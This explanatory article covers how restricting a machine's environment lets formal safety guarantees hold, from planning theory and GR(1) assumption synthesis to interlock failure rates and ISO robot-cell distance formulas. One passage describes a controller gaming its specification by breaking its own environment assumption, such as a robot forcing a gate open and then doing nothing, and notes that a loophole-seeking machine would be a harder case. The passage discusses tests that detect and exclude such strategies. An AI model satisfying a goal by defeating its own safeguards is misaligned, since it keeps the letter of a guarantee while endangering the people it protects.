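# Making Safety Guarantees Hold by Restricting the Environment

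## What does it mean to fit the world to a model?

Restricting the environment means making a machine safe by changing the place where it works, while leaving the machine mostly unchanged. This matters most when engineers want to prove that the machine is safe. Any such proof relies on a description of the machine and its surroundings, and it fails when something happens that the description leaves out. People can sometimes prevent such events by rebuilding the surroundings, as they have for fenced industrial robots, driverless metros, chip factories, automated laboratories and, on a small scale, dishwashers.

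A dishwasher works inside a closed box that holds racks, spray arms, hot water, detergent and whatever somebody has loaded. While the door is shut, it can reach almost nothing else in the house. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) treats it as a robot that the buyer takes home together with its surroundings. He remarks elsewhere that it may clean plates better than he does, but that it cleans them differently and needs no intelligence to do so.

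A robot washing up at the sink of a family kitchen would have no box. Children might wander in, the dog might knock over a chair, or someone might leave a knife under the suds or a hot pan where the plates usually go. If all goes well, the plates come out equally clean in both cases, but much more can happen around the robot while it works.

### Why a correct proof can fail

A *world model* is a description, mathematical where possible, of what can happen around a system and how the system's actions change things. A *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that scalding water never touches a person. A *guarantee* is a proof that the system meets the specification, or a sound upper bound (one certain not to be too low) on how often it fails to. The guarantee holds only as far as the world model is right. Its *environment assumptions* are the conditions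 that the surroundings must meet for it to hold. For the dishwasher, one assumption is that the door is shut while the water runs.

So a proof can contain no mistakes and the machine can still scald someone, because the proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the model, and the model may not fit the kitchen. Researchers met this problem early in their work on planning programs, which work out sequences of actions for a computer agent. Converse and Hammond (1992) explain in *Preconditions and Appropriateness Conditions* that classical planning relied on a closed-world assumption, that the description is complete and nothing outside it matters. Under that assumption, a plan works if a short list of preconditions is true, so a planner can ensure that a plan is sound while constructing it.

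Without the assumption, the list of conditions has no end. Converse and Hammond give the example of making buttered toast. The cook needs bread, butter, a toaster, a knife and enough time. The plan would also fail if the power went out, gravity failed or heat began to travel differently. However long the list, someone can usually think of another fact that would ruin the plan, a difficulty that the field calls the qualification problem. Converse and Hammond were writing about programs that make breakfast, but the problem also applies to safety proofs, because a guarantee too holds only under conditions that somebody has to list.

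Whether the list can be complete depends on the setting. An *open environment*, such as the family kitchen, is a setting in which events outside the world model can occur. A *closed environment* is a setting that people build and maintain so that only events in the world model can occur. Its *boundary* is whatever keeps it closed, such as a fence, a door, a rule, or an interface that passes only certain messages. Boundaries often have an *interlock*, a device that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, while a guard is open. The switch in a dishwasher's door latch is an interlock.

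### Three responses to the gap

Suppose the model of the kitchen leaves out the dog. One response is to expand the model to include dogs, guests and hot pans. According to Converse and Hammond, early planning researchers tried something similar by writing many frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged. Most later systems used a more optimistic and tractable assumption, that each action comes with a list of the facts it alters.

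A model can be enlarged without describing everything exactly. A *sound overapproximation* is a model that allows everything that can happen, and possibly more. For example, "a person may be standing anywhere in the kitchen at any moment" covers every child and guest without naming them. A guarantee based on such a model still holds in many situations that nobody foresaw. But the robot may then have no safe way to carry a knife to the drawer, because the model always allows somebody to be in the way.

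Another response is to leave the model alone and operate only where it already holds. Engineers use the term *operational design domain* for the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which they intend an automated system to work. For the kitchen robot, it might be "at night, with the household in bed". This approach needs a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks during operation whether the environment assumptions still hold, and a *safe state*, a condition such as standing still that the system can enter when one of them fails. Standing still is not always safe, for example if the robot stops with the hot tap running. Converse and Hammond note that in their simulated kitchen, many tasks leave the agent worse off if it abandons them halfway than if it never starts them, as when it takes the milk out of the refrigerator and doesn't put it back.

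The remaining response is to change the surroundings. One could enclose the sink, add a door and fit the door with a switch. The result would be more or less a dishwasher.

These responses roughly match a list that the cognitive scientist David Kirsh gives for living creatures in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*. A creature can improve its fitness by adapting to its environment, by migrating to a new one, or by changing the environment itself, as beavers do with dams and birds with nests. Kirsh argues that changing the environment is useful because every design involves trade-offs. An animal built to run fast on flat ground is unlikely to be agile on rocks as well, but if it can make a path through the rocks, it can manage with the legs it has.

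The correspondence is loose in one place. Kirsh would probably class much of an operational design domain as changing the environment, although it looks like migration. He describes a strategy called "Just Say No", in which a creature declines the hard cases, as when a beaver passes over a difficult stream or a predator puts off a hunt because it is raining. Nothing physical has changed, but the creature faces a smaller range of situations and its worst case has improved. Refusal also has a disadvantage, since the low-ranking male who backs away from every fight avoids injury but never has access to several females. Kirsh also concedes that in general one cannot tell in advance which cases will be hard, though there are often cues. A cue that is usually right is enough for an animal that wants better odds. A guarantee needs more, because hard cases still exist and a single failure to recognise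 one puts the machine outside its domain.

### The environment as a graph

Kirsh makes the idea of redesign precise by treating a task as a directed graph whose nodes are states and whose links are actions. He takes the notion of a task environment from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. A full description of a task environment includes the agent's starting state, the condition for success, the points at which the agent must choose, the actions available at each point, a *consequence function* that determines the new state each action produces, and a measure of cost. The agent performs the task by tracing a path through the graph. Redesigning the environment means changing the graph itself, through an action that is not one of the moves in the task.

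*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) gives a small example that helps show the benefit of this. A robot moves along a corridor of five offices, numbered here from 0 to 4. It has three actions: *inc* takes it one office up, *dec* takes it one office down, and *i* leaves it where it is. The exceptions are inc(4) = 4 and dec(0) = 0, because walls at the ends of the corridor stop the robot from going further.

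Now suppose that office 4 contains an open stairwell, and that the safety specification is that the robot never enters it. Kirsh's ways of changing a graph then give different results:

- **Remove an initial state.** The owners never switch the robot on in office 4. By itself this achieves little, since a robot that starts in office 3 can still move up. Removing starting points protects only when no path leads from the remaining ones to the bad state.
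- **Change the available actions.** The owners disable *inc* whenever the robot is in office 3. This works for as long as the robot stays as they left it, and a repair or a software update may give the action back.
- **Change the consequences.** The owners build a wall between offices 3 and 4, so that inc(3) = 3. Each of the three actions now takes any office from 0 to 3 to another office from 0 to 3. A robot that starts there stays there, whatever sequence of actions it chooses.

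With the wall in place, the proof no longer depends on how the robot chooses its actions. Agre and Horswill call a rule that assigns an action to every state a *policy*, and here every policy is safe. The proof still depends on the wall, and it assumes that nobody carries the robot to the other side.

Kirsh's own examples are milder than this. He classes scouting ahead as a way of changing consequences. A lion that attacks a herd relying only on its prior expectations has an expected return of 4.5, in arbitrary units. One that first climbs a hill to look can expect 5, so the climb is worth making if it reduces the return by less than 0.5. Climbing the hill changes what the lion knows about the outcome of an attack, but it does not change the herd. Most of his strategies improve expected returns in this way. A higher expected return does not provide a strict guarantee, which requires that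 no path to the bad state remains, or at least a sound bound on the chance of taking one.

### Who does the rebuilding

The animals Kirsh describes rebuild their surroundings to suit themselves. Machines mostly rely on people to do this for them, a process Floridi calls *enveloping*. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Industry once built envelopes one at a time, around a single appliance or inside a factory. Floridi argued in 2011 that the practice had spread to the wider world, and that drones and driverless vehicles were moving around more easily because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because they had become intelligent. His assessment of the machines is fifteen years old and no guide to current ones, but his observation about their surroundings does not depend on it.

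Floridi warns that technologies may shape our physical and conceptual environment and then constrain us to adjust to it, because that is the best, or only, way to make them work. The dishwasher is a mild example, since households buy plates that can survive it and keep wooden spoons out of it. Floridi hopes that people who notice this process can reject the worst distortions and knowingly tolerate others while they wait for a better design. Kirsh similarly worries that when animals change their environment to help with one task, the change may hurt another. Leaving a nutcracking stone in a handy place saves searching for one, but it may also show predators where to wait.

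Enveloping is a broader notion than closing an environment. In a later talk, *Enveloping the World*, Floridi counts financial markets among highly enveloped places, because all the relevant data there are machine-readable and programs can act on them in fractions of a second. He also lists these markets among the sources of pressing problems. An environment that a machine can read easily may still allow events that nobody included in the model.

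### Keeping the world as the model has it

A closed environment needs upkeep to stay closed. Kirsh expects the changes a creature makes to fade after it dies, and a kitchen becomes disordered much faster. The AI researcher Kristian Hammond studied this upkeep. In *Learning and Enforcement*, Hammond (1990) asked what it would mean for an agent to deliberately impose order on its domain to make its own learning more effective. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) contrasted this with the field's usual assumption that agents exploit the regularities they find. An agent that stays in one place for a long time can create regularities and maintain them.

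Hammond, Converse and Grass developed the idea in 1995. As Kirsh recounts their argument, a cook can lay the table without searching because glasses and cutlery are in their usual cupboards and drawers. But objects tend to scatter, so a plan that relies on finding them there will fail unless the cook, someone else in the household, or some automatic mechanism keeps putting them back. Agre and Horswill, who credit the three with the term "stabilization", stress that this work is not tied to any particular goal. In one of their examples, hospital staff cannot see whether a surface is sterile, so they wash their hands and disinfect surfaces on a fixed routine, which they would continue even if the hospital had no patients for a while.

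Toast, a program by Agre and Horswill that simulates a short-order cook, shows how much an orderly world can simplify an agent's decisions. At each step it picks something already cooking and looks up the next action in a table, cleaning a tool first if the tool is dirty. In one run this was enough to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, lay the table and clean up, in about a hundred steps. This simple procedure is enough mainly because the simulated kitchen is so orderly. An egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, with one possible action at each stage, and no action affects any object that it does not involve. Customers can only order food. The family kitchen of the earlier example differs from Toast's in nearly every one of these respects, so making it suitable for a comparable robot would take a lot of building and upkeep.

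### Assuming and building

Two engineers might both list "no child is in the kitchen" among their environment assumptions. One is relying on children never being there at that hour, while the other has locked the door. Their proofs are identical, but only the second engineer has acted to make the assumption true.

Converse and Hammond draw nearly this distinction. An agent can take a condition for granted because it is always true, as with gravity, or because the agent enforces it, as with the electricity supply, which continues because somebody pays the bill. Nobody thinks about either while making toast, and a condition nobody thinks about is easy to break. Horswill, in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, observes that when designers specialise an agent to its surroundings, it may be unclear which properties of those surroundings the agent depends on. People who later move the machine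 or knock down a wall may have no record that the machine depended on what they changed.

Two of the rules that Converse and Hammond propose for a learning agent conflict here. One has the agent keep statistics on its checks and stop checking whatever has always turned out true. The other has the agent consider a standing plan to keep a condition true if that condition is often false and within the agent's control. Both rules are sensible for making breakfast. Converse and Hammond allow an agent to ignore a condition that is almost always true and hard to check, provided that a failed attempt does little harm. That proviso often doesn't hold in safety cases. If no child has entered the kitchen for a thousand nights, that is some evidence that none will enter on the next night, but it doesn't prevent a child from entering.

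Some ways of preventing an event are also more reliable than others. A house rule forbids the child to come in. A lock keeps the child out unless someone props the door open, and an interlock stops the robot if that happens. Each measure replaces an assumption about the child with a different one: that the family obeys the rule, that the lock holds, or that the interlock's switch works. The fence around an industrial robot also replaces one assumption with another. This is usually an improvement, because an engineer can test a switch every morning but has no comparable way to test what everyone in the house will do next.

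## How does a restricted environment yield a guarantee?

Computer scientists often set up the proof that a machine is safe as a game between two players. The system is the controller that engineers design, and the environment is everything the controller does not decide, such as a visitor's footsteps or a signal on a wire. The players take turns, possibly forever. The system wins if the resulting sequence of events meets the specification, and otherwise the environment wins. The proof has to cover every sequence of events that the world model allows. Imagining an opponent who always picks the worst one is a convenient way to cover them all, and it does not assume that the real environment is hostile.

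A specification is *realizable* if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does, and *unrealizable* if no controller can. An unrealizable specification need not contradict itself. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu study specifications that can be satisfied if the environment happens to cooperate, but that no controller can enforce. (GR(1) is a restricted logical language in which a computer can solve the game between controller and environment fairly quickly.) For such a specification, an algorithm can compute a *counter-strategy*, a plan for the environment that forces a violation whatever the controller does.

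Restricting the environment removes some of the moves it can make. If S is the safety specification and A is the environment assumption, the controller's goal changes from S to "A implies S", which it meets if S holds or A fails. With a suitable A, an unrealizable goal becomes realizable. But Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) point out in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that once A fails during operation, the controller may do anything.

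### Finding the missing assumption

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, asked how to compute a suitable A from the specification alone. In their main example, from hardware design, a controller receives two signals, *request* and *cancel*, and produces one, *grant*. The controller must eventually grant every request, at the next step or later. Whenever *cancel* arrives or *grant* is on, it must keep *grant* off at the next step.

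If *cancel* arrives at every step, the controller can never grant anything, and any request goes unanswered. So the specification is unrealizable. Several assumptions would repair it:

- *Cancel* never arrives.
- *Cancel* may arrive, but there is always a later step without it.
- After each request, there is a later step without *cancel*.
- After each request, there is a later step that either has no *cancel* or has a grant.

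All four assumptions are sufficient, but Chatterjee and colleagues note that a system built on the first would ignore *cancel*. If *cancel* were a machine's emergency stop, the first assumption would be that nobody ever presses it, and the proof would hold even if the button did nothing. The second assumption keeps *cancel* functional but restricts it even when nobody has made a request. The last restricts the environment least, since it lets *cancel* stay on once the controller has answered.

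The guarantee would fail if the third assumption instead said "at the time of the request or later". A request that arrives at step 0 without *cancel* would then already satisfy the assumption. If the controller waits at step 1, *cancel* can stay on from then on, and the request never gets a grant. If the controller grants at step 1, another request can arrive in that same step, again without *cancel*, and *cancel* can then stay on forever. The new request never gets a grant either, because a grant may not directly follow another grant and *cancel* blocks every step after that.

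A weaker assumption about the environment permits more behaviour and so holds in more places, but Chatterjee and colleagues show that there may be no single weakest assumption that suffices. Their counterexample, in everyday terms, is a lamp that must either stay on until bell 1 rings or stay off until bell 2 rings. The controller can leave the lamp on if bell 1 is sure to ring eventually, or off if bell 2 is. Either assumption is enough on its own, but the weaker assumption that one bell or the other will ring is not, because the controller then has no way to choose between on and off.

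Their method therefore settles for less than the weakest assumption. It works on the graph of the game and has two steps.

The algorithm first finds every position from which the players could still meet the specification if they cooperated. It then forbids each environment move that leads out of this set. For example, suppose we remove the wall from the robot's corridor of five offices, which has an open stairwell in office 4, and a passer-by can push the robot one office up. The robot can avoid the stairwell on its own, so the only move to forbid is a push from office 3. Pushes elsewhere do no lasting harm. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this set of forbidden moves is the unique smallest one that is enough for the safety part of the specification without ruling out harmless behaviour, and that a computer can find it in polynomial time.

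Forbidding moves cannot ensure that a request is eventually granted, so the second step adds *fairness conditions*: if the game reaches a certain position infinitely often, the environment must also take certain moves there infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient set of such moves is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. A locally minimal set, from which no move can be dropped, is easier to find. The algorithm starts with fairness conditions on all the environment's moves and drops them one at a time as long as the rest suffice. A different, smaller set may still exist.

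Whoever builds the closed environment can remove a move with a wall or a lock, but a fairness condition needs upkeep of the kind Hammond described for kitchens, because it requires that something keep happening. For instance, it may require that somebody always eventually releases the stop button.

The computed assumption can also be hard to read. For the request example, Chatterjee and colleagues could not express theirs as a formula in the usual temporal logic, so they gave it as a diagram. Alur and colleagues give up some generality to get short formulas that an engineer can check. For a similar example, with a signal called *clear* in place of *cancel*, they list three sets of assumptions that their program produced. Two amount to a ban on *clear*, which they say may not match what the designer wanted, so the engineer still has to decide which functions the owner can do without.

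### Unneeded and convenient assumptions

Programs that add assumptions step by step tend to accumulate more than they need. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, describe a case in which an early assumption removed one counter-strategy and a later one removed the next. The later assumption alone would have removed both counter-strategies, but an existing method kept both assumptions. Their algorithm records which assumption eliminates which counter-strategy, and deletes any assumption whose counter-strategies are all eliminated by the others. Shalom and Maoz (2023), in *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability*, found unnecessary assumptions to be highly prevalent in benchmark specifications from the literature. Removing them gave controllers that meet their guarantees in more environments, and in almost all cases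 it also saved time overall. The saving is larger when someone has to enforce each assumption physically, for example with barriers and locks.

A necessary assumption can still be false. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions to make the specification realizable rather than to describe where the system will run. Their example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares a communication channel on a chip between two devices. An outside party can lock the arbiter, and neither device may have access while it is locked. To make the specification realizable, the designers assume that nobody ever locks it. If somebody does, every guarantee lapses. An earlier repair method deleted both the assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. Georgescu and colleagues show that the weaker assumption that each lock eventually ends is enough to keep all four original guarantees.

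A controller can also win by making its own assumption false. A robot could satisfy "if the gate stays shut, the robot finishes its work" by knocking the gate open and then doing nothing. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* treats such a result as valid but usually undesired. Chatterjee and colleagues exclude it by requiring that some environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) build a test for this fault into their software for robots. The program replaces the controller's goal with an impossible one and solves the game again. If the controller can still win, it can do so only by breaking the assumptions.

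Conner and colleagues also check each finished strategy before a robot may use it. In their trials, which included a simulated warehouse-style task and a real quadcopter, one way of writing the assumptions about repeated attempts produced strategies that were formally correct but could leave the robot looping without ever reaching its goal. The algorithm returns any strategy that satisfies the formal specification, so these loops arose without any controller searching for a loophole. A machine that actively searched for one would be a harder case.

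### From a proof to a probability

Since the proof is silent when A fails, its practical value depends on how often that happens. Let H stand for harm over some period, such as an hour of operation. Harm occurs either while A holds throughout or in a period when A fails, so

P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A).

The last term cannot exceed the probability that A fails at all, which gives a simple bound:

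P(H) ≤ P(H and A) + P(not A).

If the rest of the world model is right, the proof shows that P(H and A) is zero. It does not reduce P(not A), which depends on the fence, the lock and the people who use them. When A is a list of conditions, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. Dropping an unneeded assumption therefore tightens the bound.

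In an invented example, a robot works in a cell with an interlocked gate, and the proof shows that nobody comes to harm as long as nobody is within reach while the robot has power. The interlock fails dangerously 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or once in ten million hours. If the interlock were the only weak point, the rate of harm would be at most 10⁻⁷ an hour, even if somebody were within reach at every such failure.

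If workers bypass the interlock during one hour in 1,000, and somebody is within reach in one of every 100 such hours, then a person is exposed to a live robot in one operating hour in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). That is 100 times the hardware figure. In a thousand such cells, each running 4,000 hours a year, we would expect 0.4 dangerous interlock failures a year and 40 hours of exposure through bypassing. Making the switch ten times as reliable would reduce the total by less than one per cent, while halving the time spent on bypass would reduce it by almost half.

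The comparison needs care because an exposed person may not be hurt and a broken switch stays broken until somebody notices. If each failure goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the gate is unprotected for about one hour in 10,000. If people are within reach as often as before, this adds exposure in one hour in a million, still only a tenth of the contribution from bypassing. Longer delays would bring the two contributions closer, which is a good reason to test the switch.

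### What the failure rates cover

Engineers routinely use figures like 10⁻⁷. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide for the IFA, the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, explains them. It describes the 2015 edition of the standard ISO 13849-1, which grades the safety functions of machines by *performance level*, from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. Both scales are based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning a failure that leaves the safety function unable to do its job. The table converts those rates to years for a machine that runs continuously.

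| Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure | Performance level | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | e | 3 |

IEC 61508 also defines a SIL 4, but according to the IFA guide, no machinery risks require it. For safety functions that are needed at most once a year, IEC 61508 uses a different measure, the average probability that the function fails when needed. Machine guards usually operate more often than that, so this measure usually doesn't apply to them.

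The interlock in the example is on the border between levels d and e, but its bypass figure would be on the border between a and b if read on the same scale.

Designers choose the level they need by asking whether the injury would normally heal or is permanent or fatal, whether people are exposed often or for long (for instance, more than once every 15 minutes), and whether they could realistically get out of the way. The mildest answers lead to level a and the worst to level e. An operator who reaches between the dies of a press in every cycle counts as frequently exposed, but someone who sets up a machining centre once a year and then leaves it to run does not.

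The level applies to a whole chain of parts. To stop a drive when a gate opens, a sensor has to detect the opening, a logic unit has to process the signal, and the drive has to brake or lose power. The failure rates of these parts add up. In IFA's example, opening a gate stops five drives, and the total may be too high for the required level. If only two of the drives can hurt somebody standing at that gate, the designer should include only those two in the safety function. The other three still stop, but the safety claim no longer depends on them.

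These rates cover only random hardware failures, so they are only part of P(not A). Design faults, including software errors, do not follow such rates, and the standard deals with them through requirements on how engineers develop and test the system. The rates also leave out people bypassing the guard. The designer has to consider bypassing earlier, in the risk assessment, where IFA counts defeating safeguards as a foreseeable misuse of a machine. A certificate for level e is therefore evidence about the interlock, and showing that nobody is in the cell requires further evidence.

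### Monitors and safe states

Without a runtime monitor, a controller can keep following a plan whose proof no longer applies. With a monitor and a safe state, a failure of assumption A can lead to harm only if the monitor misses the failure, the monitor reacts too late, or the move to the safe state goes wrong. Engineers can therefore replace P(not A) in the bound with the sum of the probabilities of these three events. An interlocked gate works this way, though strictly it monitors only the assumption that the gate is shut.

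But a shut gate does not prove that the cell is empty, because somebody may have closed it from the inside. Machines therefore often have a manual reset, which a person uses to confirm that nobody is still behind the guard before the machine restarts. The monitor checks only what its sensor can detect, so people or other devices have to confirm whatever else the proof assumes.

Some assumptions are impossible to monitor as they stand. If the assumption is that *cancel* will eventually go away, no finite wait can refute it, because *cancel* might go away at the next step. The engineer has to add a deadline, such as ten seconds, after which the monitor treats the assumption as false. This makes the assumption stronger, so some harmless delays will stop the machine.

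In the game, a safe state is a position from which the safety specification holds whatever the environment does next. Once the machine reaches a safe state, it no longer depends on the assumptions it relied on while working. Those assumptions only have to hold until the machine gets there, or fail slowly enough for it to get there in time. If there is no safe state, they have to hold until the task is over.

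Stopping also makes it possible to prove safety separately from usefulness. In the request example, a controller that never grants anything obeys the rule about when *grant* must be off and breaks only the requirement to answer requests. Likewise, a robot that stands still doesn't hurt anyone, though it produces nothing. Its owner can base the safety proof on a few conditions, chiefly that the sensor works, the power goes off, and nobody can reach the robot before it stops. The longer list of conditions, such as parts arriving on time and jams clearing, matters only for output.

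Even stopping safely takes some design. Cutting the power stops a motor from driving a load, but a raised load may fall unless a brake holds it, so IFA lists separate safety functions for removing a motor's torque and for holding the motor in position against outside forces. If someone is caught between two rollers, the rollers need to separate, because stopping alone would leave the person trapped. A quadcopter like the one Conner and colleagues flew would fall if its motors stopped in mid-air, so it has to land first, and it still depends on its battery and sensors while landing.

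Frequent stops can also undermine the guarantee. Each stop reduces production, and a monitor that stops the machine for harmless delays gives operators a reason to bypass it. IFA reports that one criterion for adequate risk reduction is that protective measures should not make the machine harder to use. In the invented example, if bypassing rose from one hour in 1,000 to one in 100, exposure would increase tenfold even with the proof and the switch unchanged.

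## How does a fence make a robot safe, and what replaces it?

The robot behind an interlocked gate in the earlier example works in a *robot cell*, a space laid out so that people are outside it whenever the robot runs at full speed. OSHA, the United States workplace safety regulator, describes the usual parts of a cell in its technical manual for inspectors. A fence closes the sides where nobody needs to pass, and workers enter through a gate whose interlock stops the robot. Where material goes in and out all day, a *light curtain* can replace the gate. It is a row of light beams across the opening, and the robot stops when a hand or body breaks a beam. Pressure-sensitive mats and laser scanners do the same at floor level. A cell normally has emergency-stop buttons too, but they add little to a guarantee because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time.

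Sometimes a worker has to go inside the fence with the power on, for instance to teach the robot a new movement. The cell has a manual mode for this, which limits the robot to 250 mm per second, slow enough for a person to step away. The robot moves only while the worker holds an *enabling switch*, often part of the hand-held control unit. The switch usually has three positions and permits movement only in the middle one, so the robot stops if the worker either lets go or squeezes harder in fright. OSHA adds that the layout needs adequate clearance, so that the worker has room to step away.

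With people outside the fence, the robot needs to perceive very little. It measures its own joint positions, a sensor may detect whether a part is in the clamp, and the safety circuit detects whether the boundary is intact. The robot doesn't need to tell a person from a pallet or predict where a person will walk. In terms of the earlier game, a visitor's main remaining move is to break the boundary, and the controller always responds by stopping the robot.

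OSHA notes that a robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpieces and surroundings stay constant. Even then, a complex program may contain movements so rare that workers don't expect them. A fence protects workers from these too, because it works whatever the program does, provided the arm can't reach over it or break through. One reason to keep some solid guards is that, unlike light curtains, they can also catch a broken grinding wheel or a part that slips from the gripper.

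### How far away the curtain must be

A robot needs time to stop, and a person can keep walking in the meantime. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), better known by its number, ISO 13855, gives the rules for placing a curtain or gate far enough away. The long-standing formula is

S = K × T + C.

S is the distance from the curtain to the danger, K is the speed of an approaching person, and T is the time from when the curtain reacts until the danger has ended. C is how far part of a body can get past the curtain before a beam detects it.

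Suppose a robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the curtain detects objects 30 mm across, and C is 128 mm. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives K as 2,000 mm/s for a moving arm and 1,600 mm/s for walking. The engineer first uses the higher speed, which gives a distance of 1,000 + 128 = 1,128 mm. Since this is more than 500 mm, the engineer may use the walking speed instead, which reduces the distance to 800 + 128 = 928 mm. If the robot stopped in 0.2 seconds, the two speeds would give 528 mm and 448 mm, and the engineer would have to increase the second figure to 500 mm.

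The 2024 edition keeps K × T, replaces C with D<sub>DS</sub> and adds Z, so that S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, engineers work out D<sub>DS</sub> from how far somebody could reach over, through and under the curtain, and Pilz explains that they use the largest allowance. Z covers factors such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with age. The 928 mm therefore remains correct only if reaching through the curtain is the longest reach and Z is zero. If somebody could reach 300 mm over the top and Z were still zero, the distance would be 1,100 mm.

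The formula also depends on assumptions about people. The standard does not consider running, jumping or falling, and it covers people aged 14 and over. A person running at 4 m/s would cover two metres while the robot in the example was stopping. ISO describes its approach speeds as proven in practical experience, and its procedure has the engineer confirm that the application fits the assumptions. They are reasonable in a factory with trained adults and clear floors, but the engineer would need to re-examine them for a school workshop.

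A person who has walked all the way through the light curtain may no longer break any beam. If the opening is big enough for this, ISO 13855 requires further measures to prevent a restart while somebody is inside. For example, the manual reset button must be out of reach of anyone inside, unless other sensors monitor the interior.

### Four ways of letting people in

Some jobs need a person and a robot at the same workpiece. The 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out four ways to arrange this. Each drops the assumption that nobody is in the cell and relies on a narrower assumption instead.

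In a *monitored standstill*, the robot stops when someone enters, but its motors stay powered. Any robot movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop, much like an emergency stop. Once the sensors confirm that everyone has left, the robot may resume by itself, which saves time and reduces wear. Because the sensors replace the person who would press the reset button, they have to cover the whole space. OSHA treats this kind of stop as part of the other methods, not as a separate method.

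With *hand guiding*, the worker steers the robot directly, for example to load a heavy box onto a truck, and the robot moves only while the worker presses a control. *Speed and separation monitoring* lets the robot run while people are nearby, but slows or stops it before anyone can touch it. *Power and force limiting* permits contact and keeps it gentle. Factories commonly combine the last two, so the robot runs fast when nobody is near and, when somebody approaches, slows to a speed at which contact is acceptable.

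### The moving gap

For speed and separation monitoring, the boundary moves with the robot. The minimum gap, which the specification calls the protective separation distance, has six terms:

S<sub>p</sub> = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) works out this sum for the UR10e, a robot arm intended for work near people, but leaves out the two terms that depend on the sensor. It assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a top robot speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds. The last column below shows an invented variant in which a camera adds 100 milliseconds to the reaction time.

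| Term | What it covers | UR10e example | With a slower sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| S<sub>h</sub> | The person's walking while the robot reacts and stops | 166 mm | 326 mm |
| S<sub>r</sub> | The robot's travel before it begins to brake | 20 mm | 520 mm |
| S<sub>s</sub> | The robot's travel while braking | 50 mm | 250 mm |
| C | How far a body part can enter before the sensor detects it | left out | 100 mm |
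| Z<sub>d</sub> | Error in the person's measured position | left out | 100 mm |
| Z<sub>r</sub> | Error in the robot's own position | 0.05 mm | 0.05 mm |
| Total | | 236 mm | 1,296 mm |

The braking figure also changes between the columns, because the original inputs don't fit together well. A robot that brakes evenly from 5 m/s over 100 milliseconds travels 250 mm, five times the 50 mm in the example. So either the robot is moving well below its top speed or it needs more room. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) shortens the gap differently, by using half the robot's top speed to account for braking. This is reasonable for the braking phase, but the robot still moves at full speed until it reacts.

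Most of the extra metre in the last column comes from the delay in noticing the person. Slowing the robot removes much of that extra distance. At 250 mm/s, with the same camera and braking time, the total is about 565 mm, most of it from the person's walking and the sensor's errors.

The robot need not monitor its own distance from people. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross (2016) describe this as the job of external observer systems built into the cell. The simplest such system is a light curtain. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), industry usually implements separation monitoring by putting a light curtain around the robot's workspace and stopping the robot when somebody crosses it. Many cells without a fence therefore still have a fixed boundary.

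Researchers have used sound overapproximations to let people work closer to robots. Their programs calculate every place that the robot and the person could reach in the next moments, and let the robot continue as long as the two regions stay apart. *A General Safety Framework* gives the resulting gap as about 0.2 m, provided the system measures the person's pose continuously. Reliably locating a moving human body at every instant is harder than detecting whether a gate is shut, as a fenced robot's system does, and a guarantee would have to cover the camera and its software too.

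### How hard a robot may touch

Power and force limiting replaces the requirement that the robot never touch anyone with a requirement that no contact exceed a set force or pressure. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that ISO/TS 15066 bases these limits on people's sensitivity to pain and lists them for each region of the body. The limits are meant to keep contact from injuring anyone.

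The force limit becomes a speed limit in two steps. First, the specification treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k, so that a maximum force F corresponds to a maximum energy

E = F² / 2k.

Second, it assumes that all the kinetic energy of the collision goes into that spring. If m<sub>h</sub> is the effective mass of the body part and m<sub>r</sub> that of the robot, the collision behaves like a single mass μ, where 1/μ = 1/m<sub>h</sub> + 1/m<sub>r</sub>. Setting ½μv² equal to E gives the highest permitted relative speed:

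v = F / √(kμ).

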